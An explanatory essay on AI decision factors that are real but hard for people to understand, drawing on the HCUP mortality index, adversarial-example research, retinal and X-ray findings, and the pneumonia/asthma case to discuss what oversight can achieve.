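# AI reasons that are true but that people cannot understand, and what oversight can do with them

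## What it means to know a reason without understanding it

An AI system can base a decision on a reason that people can identify but not understand. Engineers may find out which property of the input changed the output, and by how much, without knowing why that property is relevant to what the system is supposed to predict. Oversight here means predicting a system's behaviour, catching its errors, judging the basis of its decisions and hearing challenges to them, with the power to correct or stop the system. Much of this work relies on explanations, which can be correct without helping the people who do it.

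American hospitals supply a simple case. The Healthcare Cost and Utilization Project (HCUP), which a US government health agency sponsors, publishes an index of the risk that a patient will die during a hospital stay. The index counts the illnesses a patient has besides the one that led to the admission. Each illness carries a number of points, and the score is their sum. In the weights that HCUP's *Elixhauser Comorbidity Software Refined for ICD-10-CM User Guide, v2025.1* (2024) prints, metastatic cancer adds 23 points and heart failure adds 15. Depression takes away 9. So a patient with metastatic cancer and heart failure scores 38, and the same patient with depression on the record scores 29. Thyroid disorders other than an underactive thyroid take away 8, obesity takes away 7, and even the category for AIDS and HIV infection takes away 4. Of the 33 illnesses that carry any weight, 13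 count in the patient's favour. (HCUP has since revised these weights, and it still maintains the index.)

No one chose the index's negative weights. They came from a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, which HCUP's analysts fitted to three quarters of a set of 23.8 million hospital stays from 2018. The analysts then scaled and rounded the results into points. On the remaining quarter, the index performed respectably, giving a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived about 78 per cent of the time. The guide's only explanation of the negative weights is that they reflect a protective relationship "in the context of the model".

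Depression almost certainly doesn't protect people in hospital. Sharma, Schwendimann and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Charlson and Elixhauser comorbidity indices with different weightings*, found the same pattern in 6.09 million Swiss hospital cases, where depression was associated with about 27 per cent lower odds of dying after adjusting for age, sex, type of hospital and other illnesses. They suspect the cause is record-keeping. Staff are far more likely to record a less serious diagnosis when the patient has few serious ones, so its presence on the chart is a sign that little else was wrong. *Sex-Related Disparities in the Prevalence of Depression*, a study of diabetic patients in Spain, found the same "depression paradox" and suggests that patients with depression may take their diabetes medicine more reliably and attend more screening, or that hospitals may admit them with milder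 conditions. However, HCUP's companion index for the risk of readmission within 30 days gives depression a weight of plus 2. The record-keeping explanation seems the most likely, but nothing in the index itself can confirm it.

### Faithful, intelligible, justified

The index's explanation is faithful, meaning that it names the factors the model really used, because the table of points is the model. Anyone who can add can follow it. But whether it justifies ranking one patient below another is still an open question, and studying the table for longer will not answer it.

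Even the question of faithfulness becomes hard with a neural network, and a rough account of how a network works shows why. A network is a long calculation made of small, similar steps. The input, such as a photograph or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. Each of many simple units multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values (the weights), adds up the results, applies a fixed rule such as turning negative totals into zero, and passes the result to the next layer of units. The last layer gives the answer. In training, a program runs the network on many examples, measures how wrong each answer is, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. People write the training procedure but not the rules that come out of it, which is why *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes networks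 as grown and not built.

A network's internal activity is the set of numbers its units pass along while it processes a particular input. Suppose a layer had three units, and a photograph produced the values 2, 0 and 5. Those values fix a point in three-dimensional space. A researcher can measure how far the point lies along a chosen direction, say (0.6, 0, 0.8), by multiplying the numbers in pairs and adding the results, which gives 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2. If photographs of striped things score high on this measure and other photographs score low, the direction is a concept vector for stripes. Real layers have thousands of units, but the arithmetic is the same. To find out whether the network's answer depends on stripes, which a high score does not prove, the researcher has to alter the activity along the direction and see whether the output changes. If it does, the concept is a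 decision factor, meaning a property of the input or of the internal state that changes the model's output.

Concept vectors appealed to researchers as a way to explain models in terms experts already use. Earlier methods mostly worked with raw input features, such as single pixels. Been Kim, who helped develop the approach at Google, gave the example of cancer diagnosis in Quanta Magazine's *Been Kim Is Building a Translator for Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She said that doctors care about a patient's age or past chemotherapy, and that they would find a model easier to understand if someone could show that it also uses this information.

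Some of those earlier methods turned out to be easy to follow but unfaithful. A saliency map shades the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the network's answer. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, recalled a 2018 test in which she and her colleagues scrambled a trained network's weights until its predictions were meaningless, then drew the maps again. The new maps were virtually indistinguishable from the old ones, so they can hardly show the trained network's reasoning.

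Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A simple stand-in that gives the same outputs as a network by another route has behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps of the explanation to match the network's internal activity, layer by layer. The full record of the network's own arithmetic passes that test trivially, but it is useless to a human reader. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers already have this record for any network they can run, and nobody counts having it as understanding the network.

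### Four obstacles

Legal scholars reached a similar distinction in a different way. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) noticed that critics of automated decisions used words like "opaque", "secret" and "unintelligible" as if they all described one problem. The paper adapts a classification by Jenna Burrell to separate four problems.

People may not know that a scoring system exists, or its owner may keep its workings private. Even published source code means little to someone who cannot read code. Selbst and Barocas set aside secrecy and the need for expertise as old problems, because companies and officials kept secrets and used jargon long before machine learning.

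Inscrutability, the third obstacle, arises when a model's rules are so numerous and entangled that even an expert with full access cannot follow them. The test is whether a person can work out the model's outputs from its inputs in their head. This gets harder when the output does not change in proportion to the input, rises and then falls, or jumps suddenly, and especially when many variables interact.

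The fourth obstacle is nonintuitiveness. The rule may be short and fully visible, but there is no sensible story about why it holds. Selbst and Barocas reserve "nonintuitive" for cases in which intuition doesn't help at all. A "counterintuitive" finding, by contrast, contradicts what people expected, and an "unintuitive" one surprises them but makes sense once someone explains it. They borrow their example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who wrote of "the age of the impossible-to-understand reason," in which marketers will know which shoes to advertise to people from the fruit they eat at breakfast, and police will pick out likely troublemakers in a park by their hair and how far apart they walk.

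The first three obstacles don't apply to the hospital index, because HCUP distributes it for free, the guide explains it, and a clerk could calculate it on paper. The fourth does apply, though not in its purest form, because doctors have expectations about depression and at least one decent guess about the minus sign. Selbst and Barocas imagine a purer case, in which a model's predictions of pneumonia deaths turn out to depend on whether the patient has had skin cancer. A doctor could not dismiss that as an obvious fluke, but could not explain it either.

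The classification is useful in practice because each obstacle has a different remedy. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and training or hired experts deal with jargon. An inscrutable model needs a simpler description of its rules, while a nonintuitive one needs an explanation of why the rules are what they are, which even a clear description does not provide. Insisting on causes instead of correlations, as critics often do, does not help either, because a true causal relationship can be just as strange.

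### Where understanding breaks

It helps to sort the failures by the place where a person loses the thread.

Sometimes the factor itself has no human name. In the second game of the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move startled the experts, and AlphaGo went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suppose that the program had picked up some general pattern in the position that called for the move, and write that people have yet to work out what it is. Researchers can face the same problem after finding a direction in a network's activity. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway* separates the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction, from its content, the thing it stands for. Researchers can identify the vehicle without being able to state the content. Selbst and Barocas set this difficulty aside in a footnote, reasoning that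 experts choose the input variables for decisions like credit by hand. That was fair for credit scoring in 2018, but it hardly applies to a network that works from raw text or images.

In other cases, the factor is familiar, but people can't see how it relates to the goal. Everyone knows what depression is, for example, but no one can tell from the index why it should lower a score for the risk of death.

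Sometimes people can understand each part of a reason but not the whole, because there are too many parts. A decision tree is a chain of plain questions (is the patient over 70? is the blood pressure below 100?) that leads to an answer. Engineers can try to copy a large neural network into such a tree, but as Selbst and Barocas note, the copy may need more branches than anyone can use. A reader could check any single question but still not follow the whole tree. Mathematicians have a similar problem with very long proofs.

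These failures of understanding can occur together, and fixing one may not fix the others. For example, naming a strange direction in a network's activity would not explain why it predicts anything.

### What people represent and what machines represent

Kim illustrates the first of these breaks with two overlapping circles, in a diagram that Hewitt and colleagues reproduce. One circle, H, holds the concepts people have, and the other, M, holds the concepts machines have. Kim places move 37 in M minus H, which contains the concepts only machines have. She compares it to *jeong*, a Korean word for an affection that grows slowly between people and is never romantic. She can describe *jeong* to an outsider, but to help them grasp it she would also have to teach them a good deal of Korean culture. Similarly, she says, Go players given pages of analysis can perhaps explain move 37 afterwards,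 but they cannot generalise it to other games. Experiments can test whether people can learn anything from M minus H, and Kim and her colleagues have tried this with chess grandmasters.

The picture of overlapping circles is useful but too neat. Hewitt and colleagues themselves doubt that the overlap is what it seems. When researchers found a single unit in a language network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they named it the "sentiment neuron", which made it easy to assume that the machine's concept matched the human one. It probably differs in ways no one has mapped. *Concept frustration* (2026) adds that a concept drawn from a machine can contradict the way people thought their existing concepts were related. Learning from M minus H may therefore mean rearranging old concepts as well as adding new ones.

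Some expect the machine-only region to shrink as models improve, since larger models have grown steadily better at human language. Hewitt and colleagues expect it to grow once machines outperform people, because people by definition do not yet know how to do what such machines do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as an open conjecture that people can understand the methods networks learn at all, and add that their own field depends on the conjecture being true.

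The picture also leaves out an important case, in which a concept is shared but no one can explain its connection to the outcome. Depression is one such concept. It is in the overlap of the two circles, but the picture shows only who has each concept.

### Four tasks, four kinds of understanding

How much any of this matters depends on what the overseer is trying to do.

A person can predict what a system will do by knowing its rule, without knowing the reason for the rule. A nurse with the HCUP table can work out any patient's score without knowing why depression counts as it does. The same holds for less familiar factors. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes to test a person's grasp of a machine concept by showing them new examples, such as chess positions, and checking how often they agree with the machine about whether the concept is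 present. Someone could agree every time and have no idea why the concept helps win games. However, the rule must cover new cases. Selbst and Barocas warn that people who hear the reasons for one decision tend to assume the same reasons govern similar cases, and in a complex model they may not.

When outcomes arrive quickly, an overseer can catch errors without a theory by comparing scores with results, as a hospital can when it learns which patients died. But that check comes after the harm and covers only conditions like those already seen. To know in advance when a factor will fail, one has to know something about why it works. If Sharma and colleagues are right about the record-keeping, depression is a spurious factor, one that predicts well in the data at hand but fails when conditions change, in this case how staff fill in charts. *Comparison of Elixhauser and Charlson Methods for Discriminative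 Performance in Mortality Risk* found no illness that lowered the risk of death among Taiwanese patients with schizophrenia. It also notes that most doctors in Taiwan left obesity off their insurance claims because recording it brought no extra pay. This is weak evidence about the index, since the patients were a special group and some of the illnesses were rare among them, but it shows that the recording habits behind such a weight can easily differ from one place to the next.

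Judging whether a factor is an acceptable basis for a decision requires knowing why it predicts the outcome and what the score is for. Sharma and colleagues mention two uses for such indices: comparing how well hospitals do given how ill their patients are, and picking out high-risk patients for special care. In the first use, a quirk of record-keeping may do little damage if all the hospitals share it. In the second, it would push a patient with depression down the list for help. One could reasonably accept the factor for one use and not the other, even though its weight and the index's accuracy are the same in both.

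The people a decision affects need something different, because they have to be able to argue with it. One popular proposal, from Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, is to tell people the smallest change that would have led to a different result. According to Selbst and Barocas, the three concede that contesting a decision probably also requires understanding its logic. For example, a patient might miss the cut-off for extra care by five points and learn that she would have qualified without depression on her record. She can dispute whether she has depression, but to dispute whether it should count against her, she would need someone to tell her what the minus nine stands for.

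## Why accurate models come to rely on reasons people cannot follow

The minus nine is in HCUP's formula because it made the formula fit the data better. Neural networks pick up strange decision factors in much the same way. They are trained to reduce a measure of error, and that measure doesn't include whether a person would find the reasons for an answer sensible. If a faint texture in the pixels goes with the label "cat" as reliably as whiskers do, training will strengthen the network's response to both.

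The best-known evidence on whether ordinary data hold many such textures comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly so that a network gets them wrong. The philosopher Cameron Buckner describes the classic case in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). A network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3 per cent confidence, after a change to the pixels that people could not see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that such errors arise because networks have learned patterns that really do predict the label. Many researchers had treated the errors as malfunctions, caused by chance quirks in the training data or by the odd geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions.

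### Useful, robust and non-robust features

A feature, in this work, is any rule that turns an input into a number. How furry an animal looks can be a feature, and so can a weighted sum of a thousand pixels that resembles nothing. In a task with two labels, for example, y might be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. Every feature is rescaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one over all the pictures.

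A feature f is *useful* if it tends to be high for dogs and low for cats, so that the average of y · f(x) over all pictures x is at least some positive number ρ. It is also *robust* if the average of y · f(x + δ) is still at least some positive number γ when an adversary adds to each picture whichever small change δ lowers this average the most. A feature that predicts well on unaltered pictures but fails against the adversary is useful and *non-robust*.

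Suppose, using invented numbers, that furriness has an average of 0.6 and the adversary can shift it by at most 0.1. At least 0.5 is left, so furriness is robust. Suppose also that a faint texture has an average of 0.4, but an equally small change to the picture can shift it by 1. In the worst case its average falls to −0.6, and the texture points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training involves no adversary. In the simplest version that Ilyas and colleagues analyse, the error to minimise is the negative of the average of y times the weighted sum of the features, so the texture's 0.4 lowers the error in the same way as furriness's 0.6.

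These definitions don't mention understanding. Ilyas and colleagues move rather quickly from "brittle" to "incomprehensible to humans". The step makes sense for the naked eye, because if people could see a pattern, they would notice when someone reversed it. But they might still be able to understand the pattern with the help of instruments or a good explanation.

### Learning from the wrong labels

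To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the non-robust features correlated with the labels. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, they picked a target class at random, altered the pixels very slightly until the network classified the picture as the target, and labelled it as that class. Most of the resulting pictures look mislabelled to a person. For example, a photograph that anyone would still call a dog might be labelled "cat".

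They trained a new network from scratch on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It scored 63.3 per cent, against 95.3 per cent for a network with normal training. If the alterations had only exploited malfunctions in the original network, the new one would have learned nothing useful and scored about 10 per cent. On a set of larger photographs from ImageNet, a network trained the same way scored 87.9 per cent, against 96.6 per cent with normal training.

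A harsher version replaced the random targets with a fixed rule, so that, say, every dog was labelled a cat. The visible content of the pictures was now consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would fail on almost every normal photograph. The new networks still scored 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent on the ImageNet photographs.

In a sense, the new network only copied the original, whose responses had determined how the pixels changed. But it learned what it copied through changes that people can't see, and what it learned worked on photographs that neither network was trained on.

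The result also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features misleads all of them. Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that as long as a network relies on features like these, any explanation that makes sense to people must leave out part of what the network uses. They propose changing the training, because a better description of the finished network will still have this problem.

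### Signal, bug or artefact

Later work has confirmed the experiment and narrowed what it shows. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated it and again got networks that could classify normal photographs. They also found a second kind of adversarial example, which exploits blind spots in one particular network and contains no pattern that helps with the task. To tell the two kinds apart, they checked whether an altered picture also changed the answers of four other networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Very small alterations often exploited only blind spots, while larger ones mostly used real features of the data. When the researchers randomly cropped, flipped, rotated or recoloured the pictures, about 86 per cent of those chosen to fool only one network went back to their correct label, whereas about 95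 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one.

Another part of the 2019 work has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and reported that a network trained on it in the ordinary way resisted attack. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, such a network got only 2.0 per cent of pictures right under a stronger attack, compared with 61.6 per cent for one trained directly against attacks. So the evidence that networks use invisible patterns is much better than the evidence that anyone can cleanly filter them out of the data.

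In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the patterns are useful for anything besides matching pictures to labels. They used pictures reduced to their robust or non-robust features on networks that learn without labels, for instance by filling in missing patches or removing noise, and compared each result with what the same method achieved on full photographs. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79 per cent of that performance under every training method they tried, while non-robust features fell to 31 per cent under the worst. They call non-robust features shortcuts that are specific to one way of training. That seems a fair description of how much the patterns reveal about cats and dogs, but it is less reassuring for an overseer, who may well be dealing with a network that learned from labels and relies on those shortcuts.

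Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the patterns are less strange than they look. A network can represent more features than it has units if the features share directions in its internal activity, an arrangement called superposition. The features then interfere with each other, so activating one slightly activates others. If activating each of fifty unrelated features adds a hundredth of a unit to the feature for "cat", an attacker who activates all fifty adds half a unit. The alteration looks like noise because the fifty features are unrelated, though each could make sense on its own. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made attacks more effective, and that training against attacks reduced superposition. In a full-sized image network, they could test only the second effect, and only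 through an indirect measure, so superposition is probably one cause of adversarial examples and may or may not be the main one.

Buckner questions whether every predictive feature must be either signal or noise. Some are artefacts, such as a lens flare in a photograph, which the scene and the lens produce together. The flare predicts where the sun was, but nothing in the landscape looks like it. Similarly, Buckner used to get a visual migraine whenever he cycled through a certain German forest on a sunny day, and the jagged shapes he saw predicted the forest without being part of it. Some non-robust features may be artefacts of the way networks process images. Others may be real properties that people can't perceive, like some colours that many birds can see. People's inability to understand a feature doesn't show which kind it is. To find out, Buckner suggests tracing where the feature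 comes from, looking for it with other methods, and trying to act on it.

### What medical images give away

The early experiments used everyday photographs, where a person can at least see the right answer. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the mislabelling experiment on five collections of medical images. A network trained only on the invisible patterns detected pneumonia in unaltered chest X-rays with 81.62 per cent accuracy (guessing would give 50) and classified tissue samples with 59.24 per cent accuracy (guessing would give 11).

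They also measured how accuracy changes when a network does without such patterns. On tissue samples, training a network to rely on robust features cut its accuracy from 88.55 to 76.08 per cent. But when they degraded the images with blur, noise and similar faults, the ordinary network scored 24.89 per cent and the robust one 45.78. Four of the five collections showed the same reversal, with pneumonia as the exception. The images were tiny (32 by 32 pixels) and the faults were artificial, so the effects may differ in size in a hospital. Still, a hospital that insists on features doctors could recognise should expect to lose some accuracy on clean images, and may gain a good deal when a scanner or its settings change.

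The best-known medical cases involve information that doctors did not know the images contained. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. Given a random man and a random woman, the system scored the man as more likely to be male 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked eye doctors to look at heat maps for 100 photographs without telling them which prediction each map was for. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. These maps came from smaller, weaker networks than the ones that produced the 97 per cent result, and they show where a network gets its information but not what that information is.

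Other teams have not agreed on where in the eye the signal lies. A 2020 letter by Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues on *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* pointed out that no one had yet replicated the result. Two teams then tried. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) traced the signal to the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. That network was right 86.5 per cent of the time on familiar data and 78.6 per cent on photographs from elsewhere. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used a mixed population of eye patients. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, its network ranked them correctly only 80 per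 cent of the time, and the optic disc again seemed to matter. Both regions may carry information about sex, or the methods for finding the region may be unreliable.

People can name part of what distinguishes men's retinas from women's. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a simple formula built from things eye doctors can measure, such as the course of the blood vessels, the shape of the disc and the colour around it, ranked young men and women correctly about 78 per cent of the time. Women's retinas reflected more green and blue, and their discs were more oval. The best networks do considerably better on their own test groups. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* calls the features that the networks use elusive, and compares them to the moves of chess and Go programs that experts have to analyse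 afterwards.

Detecting race in X-rays is the more troubling case, since a network could use it to treat people unequally. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021; journal version Gichoya et al., 2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays, the networks rated a Black patient as more likely to be Black than a patient of another race at least 95 per cent of the time, and they did about as well on images from other hospitals. They could also predict race, somewhat less accurately, from chest scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck. Radiologists cannot predict race from the same images.

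The team tested the obvious explanations for how the networks identified patients' race. A formula using only body mass index scored 55 per cent at best, barely better than chance. Breast density scored 54 per cent, or 61 with age added, and the patients' diseases scored 61. The networks still scored 94 to 96 per cent after the team removed information about bone density. They could also still identify race when the team filtered out coarse or fine detail, and the signal was not confined to any one part of the body. These results rule out each of these explanations on its own, but not a combination of many weak clues.

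William Lotter (2024) later reported, in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, that the technical settings used to take and process the images affect what such networks predict, partly because of biases in the original image collections. Part of the signal therefore comes from the equipment and its use rather than from the patients, like Buckner's lens flare. The settings may not explain all of it.

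A network can learn signals of race without being trained to identify it. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to read race from its internal activity, which worked 86 per cent of the time. This shows that information about race was available to the network, but not that the network used it in its diagnoses. The researchers warn that if a network's use of race led it to misdiagnose Black patients, a radiologist looking at the same images could not tell. A hospital that records patients' race could find out by comparing error rates between groups, without understanding the signal.

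### More alien or more human?

These networks do narrow jobs, so they do not show whether reasons grow stranger as systems grow stronger. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger reported that Olah, a leading researcher on the inner workings of networks, predicted a curve for how easily people can interpret models as they become stronger. On this curve, very simple models are easy to follow. Somewhat stronger ones are harder, because they have only confused versions of the concepts they need. Near human level, models become easier to interpret because their concepts are clear and recognisable. Past human level, they become harder again as they move on to concepts people lack.

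The curve was an informal prediction. A proper test would apply one measure of intelligibility to a series of increasingly strong systems in the same field, including some that beat the best people. Much of the evidence people cite in this debate doesn't measure how intelligibility changes as systems get stronger.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied an 18-layer network that plays like a grandmaster without searching ahead. They looked for six concepts that human players use, such as control of the centre and the knight outpost, a square where enemy pawns can't drive a knight away. Concept vectors from the early layers detected these concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but by layer 15 accuracy had dropped to between 50 and 65 per cent. The researchers take this to mean that AI systems grow more alien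 as they get better at a task.

That goes well beyond the data, which compare layers within one network. Late layers have to produce a move, and by then the information about pawns and outposts may no longer be needed. A low score also shows only that a fairly simple test failed to find a human concept, not that the network uses an alien one. The study's other result, from a variant called Chess960 that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, may be more informative. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.60 to 72.36 per cent in Chess960, so even the network's human-looking concepts seem to have been partly tied to familiar positions.

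In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli tried to measure the gap between machine and human categories in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started with random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90 per cent confident that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and estimated how many independent directions the accepted images varied in. A small colour picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and the images that an ordinary network accepted as cats varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of cats varied in about 20 at most. A larger network that matches pictures to captions accepted about as wide a range of images for a string of gibberish as for a real caption. Among 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had narrower categories, but even the most resistant networks accepted images that varied far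 more than real photographs do.

The gap is impressive, but the comparison is partly unfair. The human side comes from a collection of photographs, and nobody asked people which images they would accept. A person still sees a cat when slight noise shifts every pixel, so human categories also extend a little way in every direction. The study also ranks networks by how well they resist attack, so it can't show how stronger systems will develop.

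By contrast, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, argues that networks are converging on similar ways of representing the world. Huh and colleagues measured how much two networks agree about which items are alike by finding each item's nearest neighbours in each network's internal activity and counting how many the networks share. Better language models agreed more with image models, even though one kind had trained on text and the other on pictures. Huh and colleagues suggest this is because all the data come from the same world, and few ways of representing that world serve many tasks at once. The agreement between text and image models reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they leave open whether that is a lot or a little.

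Even strong convergence among networks would not show that they are becoming more human, because they could converge on something people do not share. This already happens on a small scale with adversarial examples that fool one network after another, where the networks agree on something people can't see. Evidence that machines are becoming more human would have to come from comparing them with people, ideally on tasks where the machines do better.

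Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask instead how much people could understand, whatever concepts machines use. They call concepts in the machine-only region of the two circles "alien concepts" if they matter to what a network does and no explanation could convey them to a person. Their strong principle of explanatory optimism is that people can understand everything important about how such a system behaves, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak principle replaces "everything" with "most". The optimism rests on an analogy with computers. Just as any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, perhaps any mind that can explain things can eventually follow the explanations of any other mind of its class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that this is true, and they leave it to others to define the class, so for now it is hard to say what would refute the strong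 principle.

The weak claim is easier to test. Every machine-only concept that people manage to learn supports it, and there is already some modest evidence of this kind. Buckner describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at images that seem meaningless but that networks confidently classify. People guessed which label a computer would choose, and they did better than chance on most of the images. The measurements that recover part of the retinal signal also support the claim. The race signal in X-rays, which researchers have explained only in part, is weak evidence against it, because a concept that people can never grasp looks just like one that nobody has worked out yet.

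## Judging a factor when no one can say why it works

A hospital has to decide whether to use a model before researchers can explain every strange factor in it. The person deciding usually looks at the factors and asks whether they make sense. Selbst and Barocas describe intuition as the bridge between a description of a model and a judgement of it. People make that judgement so quickly that they may not notice that the description alone didn't justify it.

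### Asthma and snow

The best-known example comes from a project in the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, which is safer for them and cheaper. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients, when a patient who died was compared with one who survived, a network rated the one who died as higher risk 86 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for logistic regression, the kind of formula behind the HCUP index.

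Another method in the comparison produced a list of readable rules. According to one of them, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because doctors thought these patients were in such danger that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment greatly reduced their risk. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But if a hospital used the rule to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would lose the care that had made the rule true.

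The researchers were sure that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, the network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

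Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's data, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11 per cent of whom had died. They used a model that adds up a separate curve for each factor, plus a few terms for pairs of factors. It ranked pairs of patients correctly 85.7 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. A talk summary, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. The team had missed it because the readable list of rules happened to include none about chest pain, so reading one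 model did not fully show what another had learned.

Even this model has features that nobody can explain with confidence. The curve for age jumps slightly at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might be due to retirement, which can change people's activity and health insurance, and the second to doctors treating patients over 85 differently. They also say that the second jump might be an artefact of the model, and that training on another sample would help show whether it is.

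Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately set up a similar discovery. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to label the animals by their background. The researchers then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier had got two of the ten wrong, calling a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using.

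The students next saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, a method that alters an input in many small ways, records how the model's answer changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. For a photograph, LIME can show which patches most affected the answer. After seeing these explanations, only 3 students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow. The study was small, and it had no control group, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without the explanations.

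Selbst and Barocas explain why the snow case is so convincing. People can see snow, they know it isn't part of a wolf, and they can easily think of a reason for the mistake, which is that wolves tend to live in snowy places. That reason is wrong here, since the wolves were in snow only because the researchers had picked the photographs that way. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas found that they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow. They suspect the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

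### When intuition has nothing to offer

Doctors knew which way asthma should affect the risk, so they could see that the model had it backwards. They have no such expectation about skin cancer, which affects the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia in a model that Selbst and Barocas imagine. The factor might reflect earlier medical care, as asthma did, or a recording habit, as depression probably does in the HCUP index. It might also reflect an undiscovered fact about the immune system. Selbst and Barocas argue that reliance on intuition fails most seriously in such cases, because much of the value of machine learning lies in finding patterns that people would never have thought of.

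People often come up with an explanation for a factor even when no one knows why it works. Selbst and Barocas mention a finding that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An analytics chief at the company involved explained that these employees were informed consumers who had made an active choice. That may be true, but if they had left sooner, he could have said that people who make active choices are always looking for something better.

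Selbst and Barocas find two default rules for factors that are merely strange. Engineers tend to assume that bad factors will be obvious, so they remove those and keep the rest. Some legal scholars assume that good factors will be obvious, and would discard any factor without a sensible link to the outcome unless the organisation using it can defend it. Both rules remove the asthma factor. The engineers' rule keeps the skin cancer factor and the legal scholars' rule removes it, based on the same information.

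Which rule is reasonable depends on how many of the strange factors are real and how bad each kind of mistake is. A factor counts as real here if it keeps predicting when conditions change and when people act on it. Suppose a share p of the factors are real, using a real one does good B, and using a spurious one does harm H. Keeping them all does more good than harm on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently if p is greater than H / (B + H). If a spurious factor does as much harm as a real one does good, more than half of the factors must be real. If it does nine times as much harm, more than 90 per cent must be. So a shop choosing which shoes to advertise can sensibly keep factors that a hospital should discard.

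### Screening a thousand factors

Testing can raise the share of real factors without anyone understanding them. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 candidate factors, of which 50 are real, and a test passes 90 per cent of the real ones and 5 per cent of the spurious ones. Then 45 real factors and about 47 spurious ones pass, so the share of real factors rises from 5 per cent to a little under half. A test that seems strict can still pass more spurious factors than real ones when most of the candidates are spurious.

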